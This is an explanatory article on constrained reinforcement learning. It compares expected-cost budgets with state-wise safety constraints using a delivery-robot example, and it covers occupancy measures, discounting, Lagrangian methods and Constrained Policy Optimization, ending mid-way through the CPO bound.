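# Expected-cost budgets and state-wise safety constraints in reinforcement learning

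## What a constrained decision problem is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robotics, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Trial and error is a poor way to learn when errors injure people or break machines, and behaviour that earns a high reward may still do harm that the reward doesn't measure. Safe reinforcement learning studies these problems. Its most common approach measures harm with a separate number, the cost, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost within a limit.

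A limit on cost may apply to the total over a whole task or to each moment of the task, and it may hold on average or without exception. A robot can satisfy one kind of limit and still break another on every trip.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

The usual model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, a description of everything relevant about its situation. For a delivery robot, that might be its position, speed and battery charge. The agent then takes an *action*, such as driving forward or turning left. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at the next step. Driving forward nearly always moves the robot a metre on a dry floor, but may make it skid on a wet one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability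 depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, so it may always choose the same action in a given state or may choose at random. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ from the start of a run. One policy can produce many trajectories, because the floor is sometimes wet and the policy itself may be random. When runs have a definite end, as deliveries do, each run is an *episode*.

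Each step earns a *reward* $r(s,a)$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later steps count, because the reward at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Short episodes often need no discounting, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm tries to maximize the expected total reward

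$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expectation, or probability-weighted average, over all the trajectories that $\pi$ can produce.

Each step has a *cost* $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward, which measures the harm of that step and is zero or positive. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Its default cost is 1 when the robot does something unsafe, such as knocking into a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. A cost can also vary with the severity of the damage, or measure the use of a scarce resource. Replacing $r$ with $c$ in the formula above gives the expected total cost, $J_c(\pi)$.

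An MDP with one or more cost functions and limits on them is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) dates the framework to 1999. It has since become the standard way to express safety requirements in reinforcement learning.

### The general problem

Whatever form the limit takes, it divides all possible policies into those that meet it and those that do not. Write $\Pi_C$ for the policies that do, the feasible policies. The constrained problem is then

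$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J_r(\pi).$$

A policy outside $\Pi_C$ ranks below every policy inside it, however much reward it earns, and Ray and colleagues apply the same rule when they rank trained agents. Policies inside $\Pi_C$ are ranked by reward alone, so a policy that stays far below the limit has no advantage over one that just meets it. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make the system usefully safer. If no policy meets the constraint, the problem has no solution, and the designer must change the limit or the robot.

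The formula describes the policy that training should produce, but not how the agent behaves during training. That behavior matters a great deal if training happens in a real building. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish algorithms that aim for safety once learning has converged from those that also guarantee it during learning.

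### Two choices that separate the constraints

Wachi and colleagues list seven formulations of the constraint from the research literature. Most of the variety comes from two choices.

A constraint can be cumulative, limiting the cost summed over time, or instantaneous, limiting the cost at each step. Liu, Halev and Liu (2021) organize their survey, *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, around this division. Their example of a cumulative constraint is a robot that has to finish its tasks on a limited amount of energy. No single step uses too much energy, so only the total matters. Their example of an instantaneous constraint is a car that must never take an action that could cause an accident. Kushwaha and colleagues add engineering examples of instantaneous constraints, including limits on the torque on a robot's joints, the pressure in a chemical plant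 and the dose in one session of radiation therapy. Exceeding a torque limit once can ruin the hardware, even if the total torque over the day is low.

The other choice is whether the limit applies to an average over trajectories or to every trajectory. An average lets good runs offset bad ones. If one run in a hundred has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, the average is 1, the same as if every run had a cost of 1. A limit on every trajectory requires the bad run to have probability zero. Wachi and colleagues observe that this stricter limit usually gives more safety and a lower reward, and they say the choice depends on the application.

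Together the two choices give four basic kinds of constraint:

| | Limit on the average over trajectories | Limit on every trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost added up over time** | Expected budget: the average total cost stays within the limit | Almost-sure budget: the total cost of each trajectory stays within the limit |
| **Cost checked at each step** | Expected per-step limit: at each step, the cost averaged over trajectories stays within the limit | State-wise constraint: no step of any trajectory exceeds the limit |

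Most research concerns either expected budgets, which limit average cost, or state-wise constraints, which require a guarantee at every state visited. Other constraints fall between an average and a guarantee. A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad event, and a conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint caps the average cost over a given fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

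### Three routes for a delivery robot

We can compare the constraints using one small example. A delivery robot can take one of three routes, and we treat each route as a policy. Each episode lasts five steps, without discounting.

Route A is slow and harmless, with a reward of 10 and no cost. Route B is a little quicker and earns 12, but the path is so narrow that the robot scrapes a hedge at each of the five steps, at a cost of 1 per step. Route C passes the top of a staircase, and on 1% of trips the robot falls down the stairs and is destroyed, at a cost of 100. The other 99% of trips have no cost. Route C earns 20 on average, including the trips with falls.

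| Route | Expected reward | Expected total cost | Largest possible single-step cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 100 |

Routes B and C rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. Route B does a small harm on every trip, and its expected total cost is five times that of Route C. Route C concentrates its harm in a rare, irreversible event, so its worst single step is a hundred times as harmful as Route B's.

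### Why the cost stays out of the reward

A simpler way to account for harm is to subtract it from the reward. The designer picks a fixed weight $w$ and trains the agent on $r - w\,c$, an ordinary problem with no constraint. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) examines a well-known position that favours this approach, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one numerical signal.

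With a fixed weight $w$, the three routes score $10$, $12 - 5w$ and $20 - w$. Route C scores highest at every weight below 10, and Route A at every weight above 10. Raising the weight from 9 to 11 therefore replaces a robot that falls once in a hundred trips with one that never falls, and a designer could not predict this from the weights without first working out the routes. Route B never scores highest, because Route C has a higher reward and a lower expected cost. This is true even if the owner would accept scraping hedges indefinitely to be sure of keeping the robot. If the owner raised the cost of a fall from 100 to 10,000, Route B would score highest for weights between about 0.08 and 0.4, but the cost would then be another number to tune until the right route scored highest.

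The same abrupt switch occurs in real training runs. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated walking robot with several fixed penalty weights. With a weight of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues conclude more generally that designers cannot tell which weight will produce a desired level of safety before they run the algorithm. They add that a fixed weight does not address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

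A constraint lets the designer specify how much harm is acceptable instead of how heavily to penalize it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be the best policy. With a constraint, the designer instead fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Most people would find it easier to choose an acceptable collision rate than the right fine. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the starker example of weighing a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency.

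*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows why searching for the right weight does not work in general. Suppose the robot's owner wants an expected total cost of at most one half. The best policy chooses between Routes A and C by tossing a fair coin, for an average reward of 15. That mixture is optimal only at a weight of 10, where Route A, Route C and every mixture of the two score 10. Maximizing the weighted sum therefore does not single out the fair coin. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but a constrained one may need chance to reach its optimum, so a merged reward cannot always replace the constraint.

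Neural networks add a further difficulty because they make the optimization non-convex. The achievable trade-offs between performance and the constrained quantity can then form a curve with dents, and no weighted sum reaches a point inside a dent. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove this for a one-dimensional problem. They also tried fixed weights on a classification task with a target of 70% for one average prediction. None of 20 weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, while a method that adjusts the weight during training hit it at 15 of 20 settings. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Their more basic objection is that fixed weights make accountability harder. Outsiders can check a stated limit, and relaxing it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight can look like routine tuning.

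Penalizing only the excess over the limit, rather than the whole cost, comes closer to a constraint, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such methods from their criticism. But according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimization, smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and large weights make training noisy and the resulting policy too cautious.

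The weighted sum still suits some problems. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend a penalty where harm is a matter of degree and no particular threshold is meaningful. A constraint also does not guarantee that the cost function measures the right thing. Critics have argued that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that a person or a learning procedure must still supply the cost, but they argue that a separate cost is probably easier to reuse, since a rule against striking people applies to a robot whatever it is building.

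## A budget on expected total cost and what it permits

The most common constraint in safe reinforcement learning limits an average. The designer picks a number $d$, the budget, and accepts every policy whose expected total cost is no higher:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard treatment of budgets on expected total cost, although researchers had worked on versions of the problem since at least the 1980s. The expected cost is an average over the episode's starting state as well as everything that happens afterwards.

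A budget on expected total cost limits the average total per episode, regardless of when the costs occur. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes simulated walking robots that incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit, with a budget of 25. Such a robot may exceed the speed limit for an average of 25 steps per episode, at any point in the episode.

A budget on expected total cost is appealing partly because it is convenient. The total cost has the same mathematical form as the total reward, so a method that predicts one can predict the other. Wachi and colleagues point out that a single calculation can also combine both. If they have the same discount factor, the expected total of $r + \lambda c$ equals the expected total of $r$ plus $\lambda$ times the expected total of $c$. A large family of learning algorithms relies on this identity.

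### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Searching for the best policy directly is awkward, because changing one action in one state changes how often the robot reaches every later state. Altman's approach is to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the table of numbers

$$q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Without discounting, $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. With discounting, later occasions count for less. The expected totals are now simple sums:

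$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} q^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} q^\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Not every table of nonnegative numbers describes a possible policy, since an agent can't act in a state more often than it gets there. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in $s$, the table must satisfy, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a q(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, q(s',a').$$

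The left side counts visits to $s$, and the right side counts episodes that start there plus arrivals from elsewhere. As Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, a nonnegative table satisfies these equations exactly when some policy produces it. We can therefore maximize a linear function of $q$ subject to these linear equations and one linear inequality, $\sum q\,c \le d$. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The resulting policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = q(s,a) / \sum_{a'} q(s,a')$. In states with no visits, any action probabilities will do.

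The same division shows that the agent gains nothing from remembering the past, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves. Dividing any policy's occupancy measure as above, even if the policy depends on earlier events, yields a policy that depends only on the current state. The visit equations show that this simpler policy has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and expected cost. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the theory from finite problems to ones with countably infinite sets of states and actions.

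For the delivery robot the program is tiny, because the only decision is which route to take at the door. If $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ are the shares of trips on each route, the problem is

$$\max\; 10x_A + 12x_B + 20x_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 5x_B + x_C \le d, \quad x_A + x_B + x_C = 1,$$

with no share below zero. A robot that navigates by camera has far too many states for such a table, and learning algorithms have to approximate the solution by other means.

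The occupancy measure contains only average visits. A policy that enters a danger zone once in every episode can therefore have the same occupancy measure as one that enters it a hundred times in one episode out of a hundred, in which case a budget on expected cost permits both policies or neither.

### How a budget can pay for a disaster

The best-known objection to expected budgets is that a policy can spend the whole budget on one rare catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

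1. The constraint limits the expected total cost and nothing else.
2. A disaster of cost $K$ and probability $p$ adds $pK$ to the expected total, exactly as much as a certain harm of size $pK$.
3. Among the policies that meet the constraint, the best is the one with the highest expected reward.
4. Some policy that risks the disaster stays within the budget and earns more than every policy that avoids it.

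The best policy therefore risks the disaster. The first three premises restate definitions, but the fourth is a claim about a particular task, and it is plausible whenever the faster way to do the task is also more dangerous.

This holds for the delivery robot at a budget of $d = 1$. The budget allows Route C, which has an expected cost of 1, but rules out Route B, which has an expected cost of 5, even though the worst outcome on Route B is a scraped hedge. Since Route C also earns the most, the best policy takes that route, the stairs, on every trip. This policy satisfies the constraint throughout, yet over 1,000 episodes it destroys about 10 robots, and the chance that none falls is about 1 in 23,000.

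Several recent papers point out that a budget on expected cost permits rare episodes with very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. *SteinGate* (2026) proposes constraining the upper end of the cost distribution to address this. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the problem to risk neutrality, which means treating a small steady loss and a rare enormous one as equivalent when their averages are equal.

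### The cap on the chance of a disaster

A defender of budgets can answer that the constraint does limit disasters. Suppose the total cost is never negative and averages at most $d$. Episodes that cost $K$ or more can then make up at most a fraction $d/K$ of all episodes, because a larger fraction would by itself push the average above $d$. This is Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{total cost} \ge K) \le \frac{d}{K}.$$

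With $d = 1$ and $K = 100$, the robot falls on at most 1% of trips under any policy within the budget, and Route C reaches that limit.

The same reasoning turns a budget into a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state, the chance of ever entering such a state is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 guarantees a chance of at most 1%. Wachi and colleagues report that control researchers have used this inequality as a conservative substitute for a direct limit on the probability. The substitute can be much stricter than the direct limit. A policy with a 0.1% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe state for 100 steps has an expected 0.1 unsafe steps, which is ten times the budget, although its risk is only a tenth of the 1% limit.

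The designer can also tighten the cap by assigning a higher cost to a fall. If a fall costs 10,000 instead of 100, the cap drops to 0.01%. Route C now has an expected cost of 100, so the robot can no longer take it every time. With $d = 1$, the best policy takes Route A on four trips in five and Route B on the fifth, for an average reward of 10.4. This policy avoids the stairs only because the robot can use the budget on Route B instead. Without Route B, the robot would take the stairs on one trip in a hundred.

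So the reply works mathematically, but someone has to estimate the expected cost, usually from sampled episodes, and assigning a high cost to a rare event makes this harder. Suppose a policy falls on 0.01% of trips and each fall costs 10,000, so that it just meets the budget of 1. A test of 1,000 trips will include no falls about 90% of the time, giving an estimated cost of zero, while a single fall gives an estimate of 10. A policy with twice the permitted risk would still complete the test without a fall about 82% of the time. Estimating a small probability $p$ to within about 10% takes roughly $100/p$ trips. Raising the cost of a fall a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, lowers the permitted probability of a fall from 1% to 0.01%, and so raises the number of trips needed to check it from about 10,000 to a million.

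### Where an average is the right measure

One could also argue that the owner has no grounds for complaint. If the owner values the robot at 100 hedge scrapes and accepts an average cost of 1, Route C is a good choice by those figures, and if it looks like a bad one, the figures were wrong.

A budget on expected total cost is correct for many kinds of harm. Fuel is the clearest example, because a litre costs the same whether it is burned today or tomorrow, and a trip that uses more can be offset by one that uses less. Wear on tyres and brakes is similar as long as someone replaces the parts in time. The climate responds to total carbon emissions and hardly at all to which trip they came from. Traffic planners care about the total hours that drivers lose over a year, and telecommunications engineers, who were early users of constrained decision processes, trade the average delay of messages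 against the power needed to send them. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) likewise recommends a budget for the use of energy and other resources, but not for avoiding accidents.

An expected-cost budget can be appropriate even for breakages. A company with 10,000 identical robots can treat falls as an operating expense and insure against the bad years. This reasoning fails for an owner with a single robot, who has no later trips over which to average the loss. It fails more seriously if the robot lands on somebody, because the person harmed gained nothing from the other 99 trips, and no number of quick deliveries compensates for the injury. Assigning a very high cost to the injury reflects how bad it is, but the budget still permits some probability of it in exchange for reward.

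### Discounting and late harm

The budget in the formula at the start of the section applies to discounted cost, which makes late accidents cheap. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a disaster of cost 100 at step 460 contributes

$$0.99^{460} \times 100 \approx 0.98.$$

A policy that is certain to destroy the robot at step 460 therefore fits within a budget of 1. The cap from Markov's inequality does not rule this policy out, because it applies to the discounted total, in which the robot's destruction counts as less than 1.

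A disaster of cost $K$ that is certain to happen at step $t$ fits a budget of $d$ when $t \ge \ln(K/d) / \ln(1/\gamma)$. With $K = 100$, $d = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is step 459. Raising $K$ to 10,000 only moves it to step 917, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of $K$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 has a larger effect, moving the threshold for the original disaster to step 4,603. Discounting also rewards delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, postponing the same accident by 100 steps cuts its discounted cost by nearly two thirds without making anyone safer.

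The discounted figure is right only when every step carries a real 1% chance that the task ends for unrelated reasons. An agent heading for a fall at step 460 then gets that far in only about one in a hundred episodes, so its true expected cost is 0.98. But designers usually choose $\gamma$ to make learning stable, and discounting harm is a side effect.

The remedy is to discount cost less than reward, or not at all. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but sums the undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps. In tasks with no fixed end, the linear program no longer works with separate discount factors, because reward and cost no longer share one occupancy measure. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg that when there are many budgets, each with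 its own discount factor, deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm can decide it quickly in every large case.

### Randomized policies

We can see from the linear program why a budget can make randomness necessary, as it did with the fair coin between Routes A and C. The program's feasible solutions form a many-sided solid, and a best solution always lies at a corner. Without a budget, every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Adding the budget cuts the solid and creates new corners partway along its edges, where the policy is a mixture of deterministic policies.

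At $d = 0.5$, the cut falls halfway between Route A and Route C, so the robot chooses between them with a fair coin and earns 15 on average. If it could not randomize, it would have to take Route A every time and earn 10. For any budget between 0 and 1, the share of trips past the staircase equals $d$. Tightening the budget from 1 to 0.5 reduces the expected losses from 10 robots per 1,000 episodes to 5, but each trip past the staircase is as dangerous as before. The share reaches zero only when the budget does, and a budget of zero belongs with constraints on every step.

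An optimal policy needs only a modest amount of randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, proved that there are optimal policies whose randomization along any trajectory is limited by the number of constraints. With one budget, the policy needs to randomize only occasionally. These policies may have to keep track of time, whereas a policy that looks only at the current state may have to randomize every time it returns to the same state, indefinitely.

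Some engineers would rather avoid random policies altogether. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a self-driving car, where random choices make it hard to explain a decision or hold anyone accountable for it. Excluding random policies sacrifices reward and also makes the problem harder to solve. The post shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. That problem asks whether a traveller on a map of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return home. In the reduction, the agent collects one point each time it leaves home, and the limits force its discounted total to equal what it would collect by leaving home once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of towns. A deterministic policy can meet the limits only by making the full tour.

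### Dependence on where episodes start

An unconstrained MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. Under a budget on expected total cost, an optimal policy is generally optimal only for the starting-state distribution $\rho$, because the budget averages cost over starting states.

Suppose the robot's owner opens a second depot on level ground, and every delivery from it has zero cost. If all trips start at the first depot, a budget of 0.5 lets the robot take the stairs half the time. If half the trips start at the second depot, the robot may take the stairs on every trip from the first, even though nothing there has changed. Trips from the first depot then have an expected cost of 1, twice the budget, but the average over both depots is still 0.5.

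Ding and colleagues work through a two-state example in which the optimal policy is unique for each distribution of starting states but changes with that distribution. In the left-hand state, the agent can stay or move right, and moving right earns reward but counts against the constraint. If half the episodes start on the left, the agent should never stay there. If three quarters do, it should stay with probability two thirds, and if all of them do, it should always stay.

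The owner might want a separate guarantee for each depot, but an expected-cost budget does not give one. This is the main objection to such budgets in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). The paper adds that using a percentile of the cost instead of the mean doesn't solve the problem if the calculation still pools the starting states, because the pooled result can meet the limit even when one starting state is unsafe.

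A company that trains a robot for one mix of starting points also has to solve the problem again to find the best policy when the mix changes. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound how much reward the company could lose by keeping the old policy, which helps it decide whether to solve the problem again. Their tightest bound requires only the original solution, but it applies to mixes for which the old policy still meets the constraint, which the company has to check first. They also note that a policy that remembers its starting state could be optimal for every mix, but finding it would require solving a separate problem for each starting state.

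### Plans that stop being optimal partway through

Reinforcement learning relies heavily on Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constraint on expected frequencies can make this principle fail. His example limits the long-run fraction of time spent in bad states instead of a discounted total, but it averages over chance in the same way. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) give the numbers for this example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*.

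The process starts in state $x$, where the agent has no choice. With probability one half, the agent enters a region it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where it must choose between two actions. Action $a$ leads to a region that pays \$10 a step, with at most 5% of the time in bad states. Action $b$ leads to one that pays \$20 a step, with 10% of the time in bad states. The expected fraction of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

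Measured from $x$, action $b$ breaks the limit, because $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 15\%$, so the only acceptable plan is to choose $a$. Once the process reaches $y$, $b$ leads to bad states only 10% of the time, which is within the limit, and gives twice the reward. An agent that started at $y$ would therefore choose $b$, but one that came from $x$ must choose $a$ to offset the 20% risk on the branch that did not occur.

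Chong and colleagues recover a version of Bellman's principle by letting the limit change over time. The unlucky half of the outcomes accounts for $0.5 \times 20\% = 10$ of the 12.5 percentage points. That leaves 2.5 points for the other half, so the limit at $y$ is $2.5/0.5 = 5\%$. Under this *residual* limit, $a$ is the right choice at $y$, and the original plan is still optimal. Later work makes the changing limit part of the state, so the plan never needs revising. In *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) give the decision maker an allowance that starts at the original limit. At each step the allowance may rise after some random outcomes and fall after others, provided that its expected change is zero, and the final cost must not exceed the remaining allowance. Chow and Pavone (2015)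 use a similar threshold, called the risk-to-go, in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*.

A second example from Chong and colleagues shows that this kind of consistency doesn't make the constraint any more sensible. A person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time, on average, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, sensible saving keeps them broke only 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the residual limit after a win is $(30\% - 0.99 \times 20\%)/0.01$, or 1,020% of the time. No plan can exceed that limit, so the optimal plan for a winner is to squander everything. The rule allows this because winning was so unlikely, regardless of the size of the prize.

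By the same arithmetic, the budget can permit the robot to reach the stairs. Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot incurs no cost on 99% of trips, but on the other 1% it finds a gate closed. Its residual budget at the closed gate is $1/0.01 = 100$, which is enough to permit a guaranteed fall.

Haviv's own remedy was to apply the limit to every trajectory instead of to the average. This stops the lottery winner from squandering, because doing so would now break the limit. But in his original example, half of all trajectories end up in the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does, so no policy is acceptable. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should apply only to what the agent's decisions can influence. They would set separate limits for the two regions that the agent can choose and none for the region it enters by chance. Action $b$ is then optimal from both $x$ and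 $y$.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also adds limits on parts of the process, because low costs early on can otherwise offset high costs later. In its example, a system must not enter a congested state if the delays and failures expected from there exceed a threshold, even when the expected total at the outset was within budget.

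## Algorithms for expected budgets and what they guarantee

A robot that learns in an unfamiliar building does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot set up the linear program. It has to improve its policy by trial and error while keeping the expected cost near the budget. Lagrangian methods do this by penalizing cost with an adjustable weight, while Constrained Policy Optimization limits how far each update can move the policy. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees described here apply only to expectations, not to individual trajectories, so the robot can still fall down the stairs on a particular run even if its policy meets the guarantee exactly.

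### A price on cost

The Lagrangian method charges the agent a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the *multiplier*, for each unit of cost. It combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The method looks for a policy that makes $L$ large and a price that makes it small, which Ding and colleagues treat as a game between two players with opposite aims. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and a higher price lowers $L$. If the policy is under budget, a lower price does. Training alternates between two steps:

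1. **Policy step.** Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. **Price step.** Estimate the policy's expected cost from sampled episodes, then set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Researchers also call the method *primal-dual* because it updates both the policy (the "primal" variable) and the penalty weight $\lambda$ (the "dual" variable). It needs little new code because many learning algorithms already estimate the *advantage* $A(s,a)$, the change in the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following its policy there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that replacing the reward advantage $A_r$ with $A_r - \lambda A_c$, where $A_c$ is the cost advantage, turns standard algorithms into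 constrained ones.

The delivery robot shows why the cost oscillates. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the price starts at zero with a step size of 0.6, and the robot always takes the best route at the current price. Route C is best at first and exceeds the budget by 0.5, so the price rises by 0.3 each round. After 34 rounds the price reaches 10.2 and the robot switches to Route A. Route A is 0.5 under budget, so the price falls to 9.9 and Route C is best again. From then on the robot alternates between the two routes. Its average cost approaches 0.5 and its average reward approaches 15, the same as for the optimal coin toss, but the robot never tosses a coin in any round. A smaller step size would narrow the swings in the price but not in the cost, and the robot would spend longer over budget at the start.

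A neural network changes its policy gradually, so in real training the cost tends to rise and fall in waves rather than jump. The penalty weight keeps rising while the cost is above the budget. By the time the cost has fallen to the budget, the weight is too high, and the cost keeps falling. Late cost estimates make this worse because, according to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty can then lag behind changes in the policy. Each new weight also changes the combined reward, and with it the values the algorithm is trying to estimate. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, identify this as an obstacle to proving tight guarantees for tasks that never end.

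Control engineers have long dealt with similar oscillations. The ordinary update to the Lagrange multiplier responds only to the accumulated excess over the budget. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added terms for the current excess and its trend, which makes the update a PID controller, the standard feedback rule in industry. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a running estimate of the disturbances that affect the cost, and treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. The paper reports less oscillation in simulation, but the method has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

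### Limiting each change to the policy

A Lagrangian method may satisfy the budget only at the end of training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep the policy close to the budget after every update. CPO therefore has to predict the cost of a new policy before the robot tries it.

An exact prediction would require knowing which states the new policy will visit. CPO uses the states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visits, combined with the actions that the new policy would take in them. If $\mu_k$ is the discounted distribution of states under $\pi_k$, each update maximizes the expected reward advantage subject to two conditions:

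$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The first condition is the *surrogate constraint*, which approximates the real budget. It accounts for changes in the policy's actions but not in how often it visits each state. For example, a robot that turns toward the staircase more often will also spend more time beside it, and the surrogate constraint leaves out that extra time. The second condition defines the *trust region*. It limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the visited states, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. A small trust region keeps the policies similar enough for the approximation to be useful.

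Even this problem is too large to solve exactly when the policy is a neural network, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. It calculates a new multiplier for each update instead of adjusting the previous one. It then checks the result against the sampled data and shortens the step if the surrogate constraint fails. If no step within the trust region can meet the constraint, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

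The 2017 experiments used a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In one task the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area, and in the other it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every experiment, while a primal-dual method with equivalent trust-region updates often overshot or undershot it. The four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method was roughly within budget until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within budget but could greatly reduce its reward.

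The experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and most added a safety margin to the cost by including the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Safety Gym, where CPO often exceeded the budget and Lagrangian methods enforced it more reliably.

### How much the CPO bound allows

The theorem behind CPO limits the expected cost after an update that solves the problem above:

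$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\alpha_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound becomes

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + 1{,}400\,\alpha_c.$$

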